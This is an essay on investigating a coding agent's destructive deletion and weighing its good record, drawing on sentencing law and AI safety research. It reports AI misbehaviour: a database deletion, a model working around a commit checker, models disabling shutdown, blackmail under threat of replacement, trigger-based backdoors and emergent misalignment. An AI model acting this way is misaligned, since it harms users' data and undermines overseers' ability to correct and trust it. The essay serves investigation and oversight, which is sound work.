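Presuming that a rare failure is just bad luck would be a mistake. Jones and colleagues note that much of a deployment's risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, a pattern closer to model B.

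Rerunning a task also requires saved records of the original run. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating alarming model behavior, lists the full transcript and a snapshot of the file system as the minimum. These may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, though another language model might be able to imitate their replies. The coding agent's operator would need a copy of the database from before the deletion and access to the same model version. The copy must also be realistic, because a model may behave better than it did the first time if the rerun looks like a test.

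### Which sense of "out of character" fits each model

Hartman and Matheson distinguish seven senses of "out of character", and model A's deletion best fits the sense of an infrequent act. It also resembles an act from a weak disposition, because the same slight tendency is present on every task and led to a deletion on one of them, just as a generous streak led tight-fisted Sally to pay for dinner.

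Training set the probability of the token that made model A's output bad, so the act came partly from something lasting in the model. This is true even though the random number that picked the token had nothing to do with training. Model A is therefore not a real case of their seventh sense, an act with no connection to character.

Model B's deletion is just as infrequent, so it is equally out of character if character is only the pattern of past acts, as the summary view holds. On the dispositional view it is entirely in character, because the model does it every time the occasion arises. It looks like one of Doris's local traits, but Hartman and Matheson require a character trait to appear across a range of circumstances, and one task isn't enough. The investigator has to find out what else triggers the behavior.

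### Varying the prompt

Suppose the agent is like model B, and its working folder contained an old note calling the live database a "temporary copy". The investigator removes the note, and the agent deletes nothing in 100 reruns. She then adds similar notes to 50 unrelated tasks. If the agent deletes data in 45 of them, it has a fairly broad tendency to trust labels without checking. If it deletes nothing in any of them, the original failure depended on a rarer combination of circumstances.

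The investigator should also reword the task. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one hateful question about once in a million attempts, but to an innocent paraphrase of it 19 per cent of the time. An investigator who reruns only the exact text could therefore mistake a common failure for an aberration.

How the rate varies with the task can also suggest what drives the behavior. The warning-shot essay describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, had to commit a small change to a software library. A checker blocked the commit because the library was full of old errors. In 13 per cent of runs, the model broke its instructions and worked around the checker instead of fixing the errors. The workarounds became steadily rarer as the researchers reduced the number of errors, as expected if the model tends to avoid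 effort. Such a tendency is a disposition, even though the model followed its instructions in 87 per cent of runs.

Changing one thing at a time is slow when there are many suspects. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied twelve features of a situation independently and at random. Six were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and its users'. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The researchers collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 test environments. In one of them, a model working as a spam filter could bury a security alert. They then fitted this equation:

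P(misbehavior) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂))

Here b depends on the model and the environment, and each c is the effect of one feature's current setting. The effects multiply the odds, so an effect that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1 per cent to 2 per cent, or a rate of 33 per cent to 50 per cent.

Strategic and non-strategic features predicted the behavior about equally well, so someone who looks only for a motive could easily miss the cause. Stated goals, conflicts over goals, and instructions about acting independently had some of the largest effects.

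Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about studying a behavior by starting from a case chosen because it went wrong. Suppose an investigator removes the word "urgent" from the failed prompt, reruns the task, sees no deletion and concludes that the urgency caused the first one. If the agent is like model A, rerunning the original prompt would almost certainly have produced no deletion either. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary results to follow an extreme one. The investigator can avoid the error by running the original prompt as many times as the edited one.

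This step is hardly practical for a model like A, because detecting that an edit has doubled a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take roughly 235,000 runs of each prompt by the usual statistical standards.

A behavior that is common enough to study may have several causes, and one can mask the effect of another. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which the model Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked it to. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35 per cent, and removing several factors together cut it to about 3 per cent. Testing each factor separately would have missed the country's influence, because moving the company to Sweden made no difference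 by itself but lowered the rate from 18 to 13 per cent once other factors were gone.

### Reading the transcript against the American conditions

The former US sentencing guideline on aberrant behavior applied only to crimes that lacked significant planning, were brief and departed markedly from an otherwise law-abiding life. The U.S. Sentencing Commission chose these conditions after reviewing case law and public comment, so they reflect experience with human defendants, and none of them applies to a model unchanged.

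**Planning.** The judge in *Booe* inferred a lack of planning because the robber did not disguise her face and parked her own car outside. An agent's transcript can give more direct evidence. If the agent listed the backups, switched off the alerts and then deleted everything, it prepared for the deletion. A stray delete command during a routine clean-up looks much more like a lapse.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not show why they acted. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how much sentences in the reasoning influence what a model does. They used a scenario in which a model under threat of replacement can blackmail a man over an affair. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. They restarted the model 100 times from each sentence, then compared the outcomes when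 that sentence's content was present and when it was absent. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect on whether the model chose blackmail than sentences about its own survival, which made almost no difference.

So a written plan is some evidence of what led to the act, but a stated motive may have had little effect on it. The real influence may also be missing from the text. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They examined 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. When they moved parts of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint, the model still drifted towards the wrong answer, usually a little more with each sentence, so a reader looking for one suspicious line would not have found it.

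Tools that read a model's internal activity do not yet solve this problem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with such tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may still help with more elaborate misconduct.

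Planning can also be weaker evidence against a model than against a person. The clerk who spends a month on a false slip has a month to reconsider. Each step a model takes depends on the text it has already written, so one unlikely sentence near the start can make all the later steps probable. The investigator can check this by restarting the task at different points. Suppose the agent deletes the data in 1 of 100 runs from the beginning, but in 95 of 100 runs restarted just after it wrote that the old database is no longer needed. That sentence made the deletion likely, so the forty careful steps after it add little to the case against the agent.

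**Duration.** How long an agent's act takes depends mostly on how fast the computers are. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and an agent could do James Carey's fifteen months of check-kiting in an afternoon. A fairer measure would be the number of points at which the agent could have stopped, such as warnings, error messages and requests for confirmation. An agent that overrode five warnings in nine seconds had more chances to stop than one that ran a single command for an hour.

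**Deviation** is the condition that transfers best to models, because the log and the reruns directly measure what a judge has to guess from character references. The 9,999 good tasks are still weak evidence that the deletion was out of character unless the agent had permission and occasion to delete things during them. The condition also assumes that the act is part of one continuous life, and it is far from obvious that a model has one.

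The guideline was written for cases in which a court had already decided whether the defendant knew what she was doing. For a model, that question is usually still open. The warning-shot essay calls a bad act misalignment if the system knew the act violated the user's intent and did it anyway, and a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm. The essay lists ten alarming behaviors for which researchers found more innocent explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down. They stopped once the researchers made clear that the instruction to allow the shutdown took priority. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* makes the same point about a model that deletes important material.

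A mistake can be typical of the agent that makes it. If an agent deletes a live database because it regularly confuses live databases with test copies, the deletion is innocent in one sense, but it isn't an aberration.

### Looking for a cause

The evidence so far should help the investigator choose between four explanations. They predict different results:

| Cause | Reruns of the exact task | Changes to the prompt | Other tasks |
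|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely draw | Failure almost never returns | No visible effect | The same tiny rate everywhere |
| Unusual input | Failure often returns | Failure stops without that input | Failure wherever similar input occurs |
| Shift of persona | Failure often returns after the full conversation | Failure stops in a fresh conversation | Failure in conversations of the same kind |
| Flaw left by training | Rate varies | Failure may survive rewording | Odd behavior in unrelated tasks, absent before that training |

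The explanations overlap, because training determines how likely the model is to draw each output and how each input affects it. "An unlikely draw" is also the explanation left when the other three fail, so it is only as convincing as the search for the other three was thorough.

### Persona drift

Developers train a language model to act as a helpful assistant, but it can play many other characters, and sometimes it slips into one without being told to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how assistant-like three open-weight models were (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play characters from a list of 275, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded its average internal activity in each role. The difference between the default assistant's activity and the average across the other roles gave them a scale of how assistant-like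 the model is at any moment.

Other AI models then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The target models stayed close to the assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

Drift away from the assistant role made harm more likely but not certain. The researchers put a model into various roles, then sent it harmful requests. The further the role was from the assistant, the more often the model complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. When they kept the model's internal activity from falling below its normal range on the scale, harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, and the model did no worse on tests of ability.

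A model's position on the scale depended mostly on the user's latest message and hardly at all on its position one turn earlier. These results fit poorly with the idea that a long conversation gradually wears the model down. To test for drift, the investigator should therefore replay the last few messages on their own, as well as the whole conversation.

Drift seems an unlikely explanation for the coding agent, since coding was one of the subjects that kept the models steady. But fifteen turns are few compared with the thousands of steps in an agent's task, so the study doesn't rule out drift.

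If the same kind of conversation makes a model drift 80 times in 100, drifting is one of the model's stable tendencies, although drift may seem the clearest case of a model not being itself. The deletion would then be in character for the version of the model that plays the assistant, even though it would be out of character for the assistant.

### Flaws left by narrow training

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected, but it also sometimes gave violent or deceitful answers to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of such questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original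 GPT-4o. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

The controls suggest that the insecure code alone did not cause the change. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers hypothesize that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers.

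If the coding agent's supplier had given it some narrow extra training, the deletion might be one sign of a much wider change. The investigator could look for other signs by asking the agent questions that have nothing to do with databases. She should put some of them in the format of the training data, since Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of code.

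The same research group also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Such a model is a real version of model B. Its log stays clean until somebody uses the trigger, so a clean record doesn't predict how the model will behave when that happens.

Narrow training and persona drift may work partly through the same mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that was in the model before the narrow training. Suppressing the pattern during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such rates change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same outputs, and says it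 is still unclear why narrow training has such broad effects.

### Whose record counts

Suppose version 1 of the coding agent deletes a customer's data in March. The developer trains it further and releases the result as version 2. In July an instance of version 2 deletes another customer's data, and in September a different instance does the same. Whether the September deletion is a first offence depends on who the offender is:

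| Deletion | For the instance | For the version | For the model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, version 1 | First | First | First |
| July, version 2 | First | First | Second |
| September, version 2 | First | Second | Third |

If each instance of a model counts as a separate offender, nearly every failure is a first offence, because most instances do one task and end. A first-offender discount would then apply to almost every failure of every model, so it wouldn't help separate aberrations from typical failures. Agents that run for months with a memory build up a history, but even they may not keep a steady character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies what happens when an agent's assigned persona remains in the conversation but the higher-priority instructions that normally help hold the agent to it are no longer there.

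The model version is the best unit to judge when deciding whether an act was an aberration. All its instances start from the same weights, and reruns test the version as a whole.

If we judge the version, however, it matters less whether a failure was its first. The clerk's first theft, or being caught, may change her, but a version's weights stay the same, so the July deletion did not affect the instance that ran in September. Each task's chance of failure would have been the same if the two had run in the opposite order or at the same time. A version's first failure changes only what other people know about it. The New South Wales court in *Smith* said something similar about a man whose earlier frauds nobody had detected, but the point holds for a version even if it had no earlier failures.

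A model family's record is weaker evidence, because training can change a model so much. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model was trained directly from GPT-4o and behaved badly despite GPT-4o's clean record. The developer should therefore not judge version 2 by version 1's record, good or bad, without a check. It can easily check by giving version 2 the task that version 1 failed in March. If version 2 fails it too, the flaw has probably survived the extra training, and the July deletion is unlikely to have been an aberration, even though it was version 2's first.

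The choice between counting by instance and counting by version matters most when many instances fail together. Imagine that a hundred copies of version 2 receive the same misleading file one morning and all delete their customers' data. Counting by instance gives a hundred first offences, each by an agent with no previous failures, while counting by version gives one disposition responding to the same input a hundred times. The investigator learns little more about the version from a hundred deletions than she would from two or three, even though no court would call a hundred thefts in one morning a momentary lapse.

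## Deciding what a good record should change for a model

Once the investigator has explained the deletion as well as she can, the operator still has to decide what the agent's 9,999 good tasks should change. For the clerk, most of the argument is about the length of her sentence. For a model, a discount could reduce any of three things:

- **Blame** is disapproval directed at the model for what it did.
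- **Loss of trust** is the access and independence that the model loses afterwards.
- **Repair** is the effort people spend on finding the cause and fixing it.

A model can need a lot of repair even when it deserves little blame. Nobody blames a car brake that fails once in 10,000 stops, but the garage still replaces it. The right amount of repair doesn't depend on blame, but on how likely the failure is, how much harm it does and how many tasks the model will handle.

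*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, also treats these matters separately. In it, Askell and Carlsmith accept that Claude can make mistakes, some of them "high-stakes", and want it to take ownership of them and learn from them without perfectionism or self-flagellation. They are much stricter about correction, because they want people to be able to stop or retrain a model whose values turn out to be flawed.

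They recommend the gentler attitude because people who are anxious about failing often behave worse, since fear distorts judgment. That may be true of models too, but they cite no experiment. The advice is about how Claude should regard its own mistakes, so it doesn't settle how a customer who has lost data should judge Claude. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, criticizes the document for framing an AI system as something close to a person.

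### Whether there is anybody to blame

In von Hirsch's account, an offender who pleads that an act was out of character admits that it was wrong and asks for milder disapproval of himself as a person. If people cannot properly disapprove of a model, there is no disapproval to reduce. Von Hirsch contrasted censure with another response to a wrong, in which people regret that it happened and sympathize with the victim but pay no special attention to whoever did it. He was writing about human wrongdoers, but by inference this may be the right response to the deletion.

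*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) discusses a public desire to punish AI, though wanting to punish something doesn't make it blameworthy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, addresses the objection that penalties work only on beings with desires and fears. It argues that agents are goal-oriented, meaning that their complex behavior tends to bring about particular results, and that this doesn't require feelings. If so, a penalty might steer an agent, but that is closer to Schlick's forward-looking view of punishment than to censure.

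A penalty also has to apply to either one instance or the whole model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that punishing one instance doesn't stop the user from opening a new chat and committing the same crime again, while punishing the whole model also punishes "innocent" instances. Leniency for a good record has a similar problem, since other instances did the 9,999 good tasks.

Relational blame, which means changing one's relationship with someone, seems easier to apply to a model. Kauppinen explains that a person can write someone off without feeling hostile and without telling them. An operator can likewise stop relying on an agent without expecting an answer from it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose account Kauppinen draws on, counts such a change as blame only if it responds to the other party's attitudes, such as disregard. An operator who doesn't know whether the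 agent has attitudes has only decided to trust it less, and can do so without settling whether machines are responsible for anything.

The people around the model can be responsible, and the law already has something like leniency for a first offence for people in their position. In many US states, an owner's liability for a dog bite depends on whether the owner knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous (Nolo, *Understanding the "One-Bite" Rule for Dogs*). Nichols (2023), in *The First Byte Rule*, argues that the rules on liability for animals, particularly dogs, should also apply to AI.

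A rule like this is lenient to the owner, and the first bite matters because it gives the owner notice. The argument from notice failed for ordinary crimes like the clerk's, but it works better for operators, who may not know that an agent will delete live databases until it does.

The comparison with dogs is limited because a dog usually has one owner, while a model version may have thousands of operators. A deletion at one company is a warning to the others only if they hear about it. But cases such as PocketOS have been widely reported, so a company that lets an agent delete its only backups may struggle to argue that it could not have known of the risk.

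Some agents may also be too dangerous for a one-bite rule, just as it would be odd to excuse a wolf's keeper because the wolf had never bitten anyone before. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock proposes sorting agents by how domesticated or dangerous they are.

### Frailty in a manufactured system

Von Hirsch also appealed to sympathy for weaknesses that most people share. Some of models' mistakes look like human ones. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* describes language models that guess well-known places such as "America" when asked about somewhere more exotic. Some models also remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. If the coding agent overlooked a warning halfway through a long log, a tired engineer might well sympathize.

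However, the same article reports that models got better at this after researchers trained them on more examples of retrieving information from long texts. Nobody can retrain the clerk that way, and we tolerate weakness in people partly because we can't redesign them as a developer can, within limits, redesign a model.

Askell and Carlsmith call Anthropic's training methods "imperfect and imprecise" and say that AI systems are often fragile in ways that are hard to anticipate. These limits are a fair reason to judge a developer less harshly if it searched for a flaw and missed it, but not if it found the flaw and didn't try to fix it.

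Engineers use "tolerance" to mean how far a part may deviate from its specification, and the amount depends on what the part has to do. That meaning seems better for judging a model. A failure rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable when the failure is a misplaced comma, but it is far too high when the failure is a deleted database.

Respect for past restraint applies slightly better to models. Suppose the agent had to delete something in 200 of the good tasks, and each time it first checked what it was deleting. Those tasks are good evidence that it habitually checks. But von Hirsch thought respect was due to people whose inhibitions had held, and we can't tell from the log whether the agent ever had to resist an inclination to skip the check.

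### A second chance without a memory

A second chance lets a person take blame seriously. The clerk will remember her conviction, but the model instance that deleted the data has ended. It may have written a fluent apology at the end of the task, but later instances won't have read it.

One way to warn agents about penalties is to put the warning in the text they read. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a platform could require agents to read about the punishments earlier agents received there before letting them in. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, with penalties that rise from warnings to temporary limits and eventually bans. Since some agents keep no memory, the rules let both agents and their operators look up an agent's standing. Even if neither responds, the penalties limit the damage by restricting what the agent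 can do.

It is unclear how effective written disapproval is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that sanctions in a simulated society did not change how the sanctioned agents behaved. However, the study tested only Grok models, and most of the crimes came from one agent whose prompt had set it up to offend.

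The coding agent's operator could test a warning if the failure is repeatable. Suppose the agent deletes data in 90 of 100 reruns, but in only 2 of 100 when the prompt includes a warning about the earlier deletion. Then the warning works, whether or not the change counts as remorse. If the failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the operator could not rerun the task enough times to tell whether the warning helps.

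The other way is retraining, which produces a new version. A developer can test that version before release, so it doesn't need to presume that the version will do better, as von Hirsch presumed of first offenders. Unlike the clerk, who gets her second chance before showing what she will do with it, a model should have to pass those tests first.

### Lower risk and wider access

The lower-risk argument applies most directly to models because it doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. Askell and Carlsmith write that we usually trust a person or system to the extent that we have insight into its intentions and abilities, from direct checks, a track record or both. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

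But the record has to stay with the model that earned it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on markets for AI agents, argues that reputation deters misconduct less when an agent can quickly resume business after misbehaving and no identifiable person behind it faces serious consequences. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that copies itself and gets new credentials to a "phoenix company", which people set up to avoid the liabilities of an old one. An operator should check that a new agent with a clean record isn't a failed one under another name.

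A genuine record can also mislead if people reduce it to a single score. *Deliberative Curation* scores an agent's reputation as

α / (α + β),

where α and β both start at 1, each good outcome adds one to α, and each bad outcome adds one to β. If the deletion was the coding agent's last task, its score was 10,000/10,001 before and 10,000/10,002 after. It would fall from 0.9999 to 0.9998, and a typo would have lowered it by the same amount. The protocol deals with severity separately, by giving serious violations more weight when it sets penalties. Anyone who decides an agent's permissions needs a similar second step.

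Trust should also depend on the kind of task. Askell and Carlsmith want people to extend autonomy according to the type of situation and level of risk, and they give extra weight to irreversible harm. An agent that has fixed thousands of bugs has earned some trust to fix more, but much less to handle a company's backups.

An agent can lose some trust without losing all of it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies a system whose only penalty is removal. The paper suggests that more proportional penalties might reduce the harm from wrongly accusing an agent, but would weaken the incentive to obey the rules. That drawback matters less for the coding agent if it doesn't act to protect its access. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that those who deal with an agent narrow its standing in proportion to a breach and restore it after a remedy, which seems sensible for the operator too.

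### What one transcript can show

The case for a discount rests mainly on how little we can infer about a model's general disposition from one transcript. Suppose a careless agent deletes live data once in 100 tasks and a careful one does so once in 10,000. A deletion is 100 times more likely from the careless agent, so someone who reads only the transcript of a deletion will probably conclude that the agent is careless. A record of 9,999 other tasks without a deletion would correct that mistake, because a careless agent would have practically no chance of producing it. This argument relies only on probability, unlike von Hirsch's plea.

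Reading too much into the transcript can do damage. The company might replace the agent with one that fails more often but whose failures haven't yet drawn attention. Or the developer might train the model hard against this one mistake. Askell and Carlsmith say that training Claude on even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. They worry that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, training an agent never to delete anything might make it overcautious in work unrelated to databases.

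Giving an agent credit for a good record seems to be a matter of accuracy rather than leniency, since an accurate judge uses all the evidence and would count a bad record against the agent just as readily. The discount should therefore only correct an overestimate of the agent's failure rate.

The sceptic could add that one transcript can be strong evidence of a narrow disposition even when it is weak evidence of a general one. If the agent deletes the data again on most reruns, the transcript has revealed a disposition that did not appear in 9,999 good tasks.

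The operator can't tell which kind of failure it was before someone reruns the task. *Deliberative Curation* proposes quarantining an agent that seems to be malfunctioning instead of punishing it immediately. Quarantine suits the coding agent, because suspending its power to delete for a few days does little harm. The protocol also treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of hostile intent. That rule would be a poor guide here, because an agent that always believes a false label would fail systematically without any hostility.

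### Repetition and borrowed trust

The main argument against a discount is that the same failure can recur many times before anyone responds. When the bank discovers the clerk's theft, it can stop her before she steals again. But if a model version deletes data once in 10,000 tasks and handles a million tasks a day, it will do so about 100 times a day. If the developer takes three days to learn of the problem and respond, there will be about 300 deletions, nearly all by instances that had never failed before, and a discount that looks reasonable for one deletion would apply to all of them. Askell and Carlsmith give a similar reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgment: its errors can be "duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct.

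A defender of the discount can answer that scale multiplies the good work as well. The model completed about three million tasks in those three days, and human engineers delete things by accident too. If they would have caused 600 deletions in the same amount of work, replacing the model with people would make matters worse. A good record can therefore support keeping the model in use, but it shouldn't reduce the effort spent on fixing it, because the developer can predict roughly how many customers each day of delay will harm.

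The other argument against a discount is that the good record may have helped cause the harm. Suppose the operator gave the agent permission to delete data only after it had completed 5,000 tasks without a mistake. The record would have helped make the deletion possible, just as the priest's reputation helped him offend in *Ryan*. The special rule in New South Wales takes away the credit for a good record that helped someone commit a child sexual offence, and a similar rule could be made for models.

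But the agent is only partly comparable to the priest, who knew that people trusted him and took advantage of it. We have no evidence that the agent behaved well in order to gain access. The operator made the mistake of treating a record of bug fixes as evidence about deletions. Applied literally, the rule would also deny credit to every model whose good record had ever earned it access.

The rule makes more sense for a model that behaves better when it appears to be under observation, because its record would overstate how well it will behave once it has the access. For ordinary cases, a narrower rule against using the same evidence twice seems enough. The operator granted the permission because of the 5,000 tasks, so they add nothing to the case for restoring it. The operator needs new evidence from tasks in which the agent has something to delete.

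### If the deletion was an unlikely draw

Suppose the investigator reruns the failed task 100 times and sees no deletion. She rewords the task, tries similar ones and still finds no cause, so she concludes that the deletion was an unlikely random output.

On this finding, the deletion was an aberration in the sense that it was rare. The operator should not call the agent careless or replace it because of this one task. Any blame belongs to the people who let an agent delete a live database without a second check. If they had no reason to expect trouble, they would get leniency this time under a one-bite rule.

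The agent should keep its ordinary work but lose its standing permission to delete. Suppose the failed task was a bug fix that required no deletion, and only the 200 tasks mentioned earlier required any. If the chance of a wrongful deletion is the same on every task, limiting the permission to tasks that need it would cut the expected number of wrongful deletions in the next 10,000 tasks from 1 to 0.02. When a task does need deletion, the software should move the data to a holding area for 30 days, and a person should approve any permanent deletion. The agent can't approve it, because whatever led it to request a wrongful deletion could also lead it to approve one.

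The operator should restore as much of the customer's data as possible and send the logs to the developer, who can combine them with logs from other companies. The developer should not retrain the model on this transcript alone, because nobody has found a cause to train against and the new version would not have the old one's record of 9,999 good tasks. But the developer can't accept the failure rate the way a small operator might, so it should build the limits on deletion into the product for every customer and keep looking for a way to lower the rate.

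The finding is provisional because 100 clean reruns can't prove it. If the agent wrongly deletes data again in the next 10,000 tasks despite the new limits, the operator should reopen the investigation. Such a deletion would have only about a 2 per cent chance of happening in those tasks if the finding and the estimated rate were right.

### If the deletion had a repeatable trigger

Now suppose the cause was the old note calling the live database a "temporary copy". The agent deletes the data on nearly every rerun, and similar notes usually mislead it on unrelated tasks too.

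The deletion was then in character for this version, and the good record doesn't justify a discount. None of the 9,999 good tasks contained such a note, so they are not evidence of how the agent responds to one. Refusing the discount doesn't imply that the model meant any harm.

Every instance of this version should lose the power to delete, even for customers whose logs are clean. The agent can still read files and draft changes for a person to apply. Operators also need to know how many of their tasks could set off the failure. Jones and colleagues define behavior frequency as the share of prompts whose probability of eliciting the behavior exceeds a chosen threshold. This share would be much higher for a company whose folders are full of outdated labels than for one with tidy folders.

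Removing the note would protect only one customer. Operators should have their software check whether a database is live and block the deletion if it is, whatever the label says. The developer should train a new version to verify labels, then test it on the original task, on reworded notes and on unrelated tasks with misleading labels. It should also test the new version on ordinary work, in case the training changed something else.

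If the new version completes about 300 varied tasks with misleading labels without deleting anything, the developer can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of such tasks. Even then, operators should restore the permission in stages, starting with copies of databases and then allowing reversible deletions.

The developer and the operators may have had no warning before the first deletion, but the investigator's report gives them one. Under a one-bite rule, anyone who has read it and still lets this version keep permission to delete live data would be liable for the next deletion.
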